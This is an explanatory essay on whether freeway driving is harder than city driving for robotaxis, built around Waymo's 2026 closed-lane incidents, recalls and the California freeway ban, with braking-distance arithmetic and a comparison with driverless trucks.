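The first two rows differ only in caution. Lowering the limit prevents most of the dangerous crossings, but the car then stops at half of the harmless puddles. The third row keeps the original limit and halves the error in the car's readings, and both kinds of mistake nearly disappear. For a given version of the software, then, more caution means fewer rash errors but more timid ones, while a car that misreads less can make fewer of both. The same applies to waiting behind a double-parked van, because a car that could tell at once whether the van had parked would not need to wait for a minute.

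The flood errors fit this model well. The school bus errors fit it less well, because in some of them the car wasn't uncertain. The recalled software misjudged who was in whose way and acted on that. On 12 January the car was careful enough to ask a person, but the wrong answer sent it past the bus. More caution would have helped only if the car had also been trained to question the answer.

Caution is therefore more a response to uncertainty than a general requirement for safety. When the software can't interpret a scene, stopping is often the better choice, even though it blocks lanes. But most of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers comes from junctions, pedestrians and cyclists, where constant attention and quick braking probably matter more than a willingness to wait. Waymo's cars also became bolder without a rise in their injury rate, which supports this conclusion. The stoppage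 reports that California already holds could test it further. If long stops per mile fell over the same months, the cars were probably interpreting the street better. If they didn't, the bolder driving may have changed how the cars looked to other drivers more than how often they got stuck.

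## Is city driving harder for a robotaxi than freeway driving?

The usual answer is yes. A freeway has no junctions, crossings or parked cars, and all traffic on one side goes the same direction. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, argued in an October 2017 Medium post that city driving is difficult. He called driving in San Francisco "kind of ridiculous", according to Business Insider. Government Technology reported that he told reporters the complexity of the city's streets was "exponentially harder". The article's examples were passing double-parked cars by using the oncoming lane, dealing with emergency vehicles and getting through construction zones.

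Cruise's ratio of 24 to 1 for meeting double-parked cars downtown rather than in the suburbs put a number on one of these.

Vogt saw the difficulty as an advantage, because a car that meets hard situations more often gives engineers more examples to work on. Suburban test cars would have to drive 24 times as far as city cars to collect 1,000 examples of passing a double-parked car. *How Waymo handles autonomous driving in SF* (Crowe, 2021) contrasted this approach with that of Waymo, which started in places that were easier to drive in.

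### What the Cruise comparison measured

Cruise compared city driving with suburban driving, not freeway driving. Vogt said there was "almost no comparison" between the two, according to Elite Limousine's *The Traffic of San Francisco may Benefit Autonomous Car Testing*. Suburban streets have a good deal in common with city streets, including junctions, driveways, cyclists and low speeds, while freeways have almost none of these.

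How easy a road looks depends on which situations are counted. Freeways would look even easier than suburbs in a count of double-parked cars, since hardly anybody double-parks there. But San Francisco's streets would look very easy in a count of freeway hazards, such as merging at 65 mph, a mattress lying in the lane or a stationary queue just beyond a bend. Cruise's ratio also measures only how often a situation comes up, not how hard it is to handle or what happens if the car gets it wrong.

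Emergency vehicles and construction zones, two of the three examples from 2017, also appear on freeways. They are rarer there, but Waymo took its cars off freeways in 2026 because of them.

The order in which Waymo opened its services is some evidence against the usual view that city driving is harder than freeway driving. Waymo sold driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, then in San Francisco, and only then on freeways. A Waymo spokesperson told Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) that the company's automated cars had driven on California's freeways for years before it offered public rides there. Freeways shorten many trips, so Waymo would have had good reason to open them sooner if they were simply easier.

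### What changes at 65 mph

A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. Braking at 5 m/s², firmly but well short of an emergency stop, a car needs about 12.5 m to stop from 25 mph and about 84 m from 65 mph. Its kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed, so it has 6.8 times as much to lose at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

| | From 25 mph | From 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
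| Braking distance | 12.5 m | 84 m |
| Braking distance plus half a second to react | 18 m | 99 m |
| Time spent braking | 2.2 s | 5.8 s |
| Distance covered in ten seconds without braking | 112 m | 291 m |

At freeway speed, a car takes longer to stop, so the software has to recognise a problem much farther away. At 99 m, a 70 cm traffic cone looks about as big as a 13 cm one would at 18 m. If the car recognises that its lane is closed only 60 m before the first obstacle, it can stop from 25 mph with 42 m to spare, but from 65 mph it would still be doing about 44 mph when it reached the obstacle.

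Cones are also awkward because most of the boundary they mark is empty road. If they stand 30 m apart, a car that can identify them at 100 m sees three or four at a time, and its software has to treat the gaps between them as a wall. This is much the same problem as the driveway chains, but with cones the car has less time to solve it.

In a city, a robotaxi that can't interpret a scene can usually stop, delaying the traffic behind it, but on a freeway the drivers behind may not be able to stop in time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 29 m to stop from 25 mph and 128 m from 65 mph. In October 2025, a Waymo car stopped in a lane of US 101, and the crash that followed sent a pickup truck off the road.

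Other kinds of help also work less well at speed. At 65 mph, a car waiting ten seconds for an answer from remote staff travels 291 m unless it slows down. In San Francisco, a flagger stopped a Cruise car by stepping in front of it, and a fire crew held another by chocking its tyre, but nobody can do either to a car at that speed.

Freeways have shoulders, which city streets lack. A 10-foot shoulder fits Waymo's Jaguar with 90 cm to spare, and a car in the right-hand lane can often pull onto it and be fairly safe. But a car in the far left lane of four may need three lane changes to get there. At five seconds each, with a gap open every time, that takes 15 seconds and more than 400 m. Some stretches have no shoulder, including where the Waymo stopped on US 101, and roadworks often take up the shoulder first.

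Hesitation also causes more trouble on a freeway ramp than at a city kerb. Suppose the near lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour at 65 mph, and a robotaxi must keep one second from the vehicle ahead and two seconds from the one behind. If it joins at the speed of the traffic, it needs a three-second gap and waits about two seconds for one, by the formula used earlier for passing a van. If it stops at the end of the ramp and then accelerates at 2.5 m/s², it takes 11.6 seconds to reach 65 mph and falls 5.8 seconds behind the traffic on the way. It therefore needs a gap of nearly nine seconds, and the average wait is about 45 seconds. Meanwhile, the stopped car is in the way of other drivers trying to pick up speed.

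### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, and later in Miami and Austin. It was the first company to offer fully driverless freeway rides to the public in the United States, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

The clearest record of what went wrong comes from Waymo's recall filings and press accounts of them. All the dates are in 2026.

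| Date | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same, also in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed with cones for construction |

The first 13 entries all happened on three days. The cars that went wrong on the same day may well have met the same closure, and since they run the same software, a mistake by one is likely to be repeated by the next. The 13 entries are therefore closer to three independent failures than to 13. This makes the software's failure rate less alarming, but the danger to people working behind the cones more so, because several cars may have driven in one after another. A company that noticed the first entry each day quickly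 enough could have kept the others out.

The Phoenix closures had been planned before the cars set off. According to the July version of NHTSA's copy of the June recall filing, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures. The Bay Area failure a month later was different. The cones there stood beside the lane the cars were already using, and the cars drove through the gaps.

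According to the filing, the May entries happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The filing doesn't specify those hazards, but a truck might, for example, drift towards the robotaxi from the left while a coned-off lane lies open on the right. The software can stay in its lane and risk being hit, brake hard with traffic close behind, or move right. If the penalty for crossing a line of cones is set too low, it will move right. On a 25 mph street, the car could simply brake and would have little reason to enter the closed lane.

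*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reprinted a 19 May post by Elliot Slade, the passenger whose car swerved through cones and sped along the closed lane. The date suggests that his was one of the seven. Slade wrote that the car also sped away from the police and that he "felt utterly helpless".

### The June recall and the return

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries. Its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company filed it on 17 June. The recall covered all 3,871 cars able to drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June and had updated all of the cars by 29 June.

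The update was meant to help cars recognise freeway construction zones better and give those zones higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Separately, Waymo improved its tracking of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one.

Slowing down restores some of the margin the car has in a city. It is also safer in a closed lane than in an open one, because there should be no fast traffic behind. But the rule applies only once the car suspects that it is in a construction zone, and failure to recognise the zone was one of the two causes.

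According to the filing, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. But Holt (2026) reported the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* on 29 July, and Barmann wrote the next day that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. The company most likely restarted in stages, perhaps with empty cars or in other cities first.

### A police traffic break and a state ban

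By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. In the next recall filing, Rivers counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes".

The DMV also described a group of three, but dated it to 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Either there were two groups within five days, or the department and the company gave one event different dates. Entries on 9 November would mean that the update had failed within three days. Two groups seems more likely, since Waymo had no reason to choose a date that made its own fix look worse.

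On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came to a traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Officers were clearing debris. Rivers reported that the Waymo tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

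A traffic break has no cones or signs, so drivers have to take their instructions from how the patrol cars are moving. Apart from their lights, those cars look like slow vehicles with free space beside them. San Francisco's drivers wanted robotaxis stuck behind delivery vans to go around them when there was room. On Interstate 280, going around was the wrong thing to do, but the car could only have known that by working out why the traffic was slow.

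The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public six days later. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that the department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones where people were working. The department stressed that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", pointed out that nobody was hurt on US 101, and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Surface streets were unaffected.

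On 20 November, Waymo announced recalls that included one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. The closed-lane recall covered the newer sixth generation of Waymo's system, which the June recall had not. Claims Journal wrote that Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane events. At the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

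### What Waymo has to prove

Before freeways reopen to Waymo's driverless cars, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. It has set no timetable. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for both driverless testing and commercial service. Waymo therefore can't gather the evidence with empty cars, but it is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car.

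Rare failures take a lot of driving to rule out. If the department wanted to be 95% sure that the cars enter fewer than one in every 1,000 closed lanes they meet, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry. When a specialist takes over early, as a careful one should, nobody sees what the car would have done next, so the test is harder to interpret. Waymo can fill some of the gap by replaying those moments in simulation, but its simulations presumably didn't predict the October entries.

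### Which view the record supports

Freeways have been easier for Waymo than cities in one sense, but not in every way. Waymo reported 24 entries into closed freeway lanes in about a year and no collisions from them, while its cars in San Francisco had 1,593 long stops in one afternoon and evening. But the city service carried on after the blackout and after the jam of 4 July, whereas freeway rides in California were suspended from 19 May until late June or late July, and again from 11 November. Those suspensions covered between 15% and 24% of the days from the launch to the end of November 2026.

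The DMV reacted more to the potential harm than to the harm done. A robotaxi stopped at a dark traffic light delays people, but one driving at freeway speed in a closed lane is heading toward people on foot who have only cones to protect them. The fault had also recurred. Waymo reported 13 such entries in the six months after the launch, or about one every two weeks. If the 11 entries in the four and a half months after the late-June return are the full count for that period, the rate was about the same. The fleet was larger by then, so the rate per car may have fallen, and it is hard to judge a trend from entries that come in clusters. Still, nothing here suggests that the June recall solved the problem.

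A fairer measure would be the share of closures the cars wrongly entered, compared with the share for human drivers, who also drive into roadworks, sometimes fatally. Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars passed correctly. The cars failed at about one closure in 400 if that number was 10,000 in the year, or about one in 4,000 if it was 100,000, in which case "isolated" would be a more reasonable word.

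An invented example shows how a freeway can be as dangerous as a city even though far less happens on it. Suppose a city car meets 50 odd situations in every 1,000 miles and misreads 2% of them, which makes one mistake. If nine in ten mistakes end in a harmless stop, the car makes 0.1 dangerous mistakes per 1,000 miles. Suppose a freeway car meets only two odd situations over the same distance but misreads 5% of them because its software has learned from fewer examples, as Vogt's own argument would predict. That makes 0.1 mistakes, and if none can end in a harmless stop, the freeway car makes dangerous mistakes at the same rate as the city car, but at 65 mph.

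Waymo's crash record covers only surface streets, so it is little help in comparing city and freeway driving. Excluding junction, pedestrian and cyclist crashes, which are rare on freeways, cuts the cars' advantage over human drivers in injury crashes from 82% to about 67%. The remaining crashes happened on city streets too, so this is only weak evidence that the advantage may be smaller on freeways.

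This evidence suggests that a robotaxi meets many more problems per mile in a city than on a freeway, but has fewer safe ways to deal with a problem on a freeway. Vogt was right about how often the hard cases come up, but he was comparing places where a robotaxi that can't handle a situation can nearly always stop.

### Why driverless trucks began on freeways

Driverless trucks seem to support the usual view that city driving is harder, because their developers chose freeways first. Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, about half a year before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public.

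Physics can't have been the reason, because a loaded truck that brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 120 m to stop from 65 mph, 1.5 times as far as the car in the example above. But a trucking company can choose a route between depots close to the ramps, check that one corridor for closures before each trip, and delay the load if something looks wrong. A taxi company sends its cars wherever riders want to go, which for Waymo meant any ramp in five metropolitan areas. City streets are also harder for a truck than for a taxi, because a long trailer needs more room to turn.

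So the truckers' choice shows only that one well-studied stretch of freeway is easier to automate than a city, not that freeways in general are. Freeway roadworks are a problem for both trucks and robotaxis, because they move and the map is wrong wherever they appear.

In April 2026, California approved rules allowing the testing and commercial use of heavy driverless vehicles, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Driverless trucks there will encounter the same kind of cones that Waymo's cars drove between in May. A fully loaded truck that drove into the closed lane at the same speed would have about 16 times the kinetic energy of a Waymo Jaguar.
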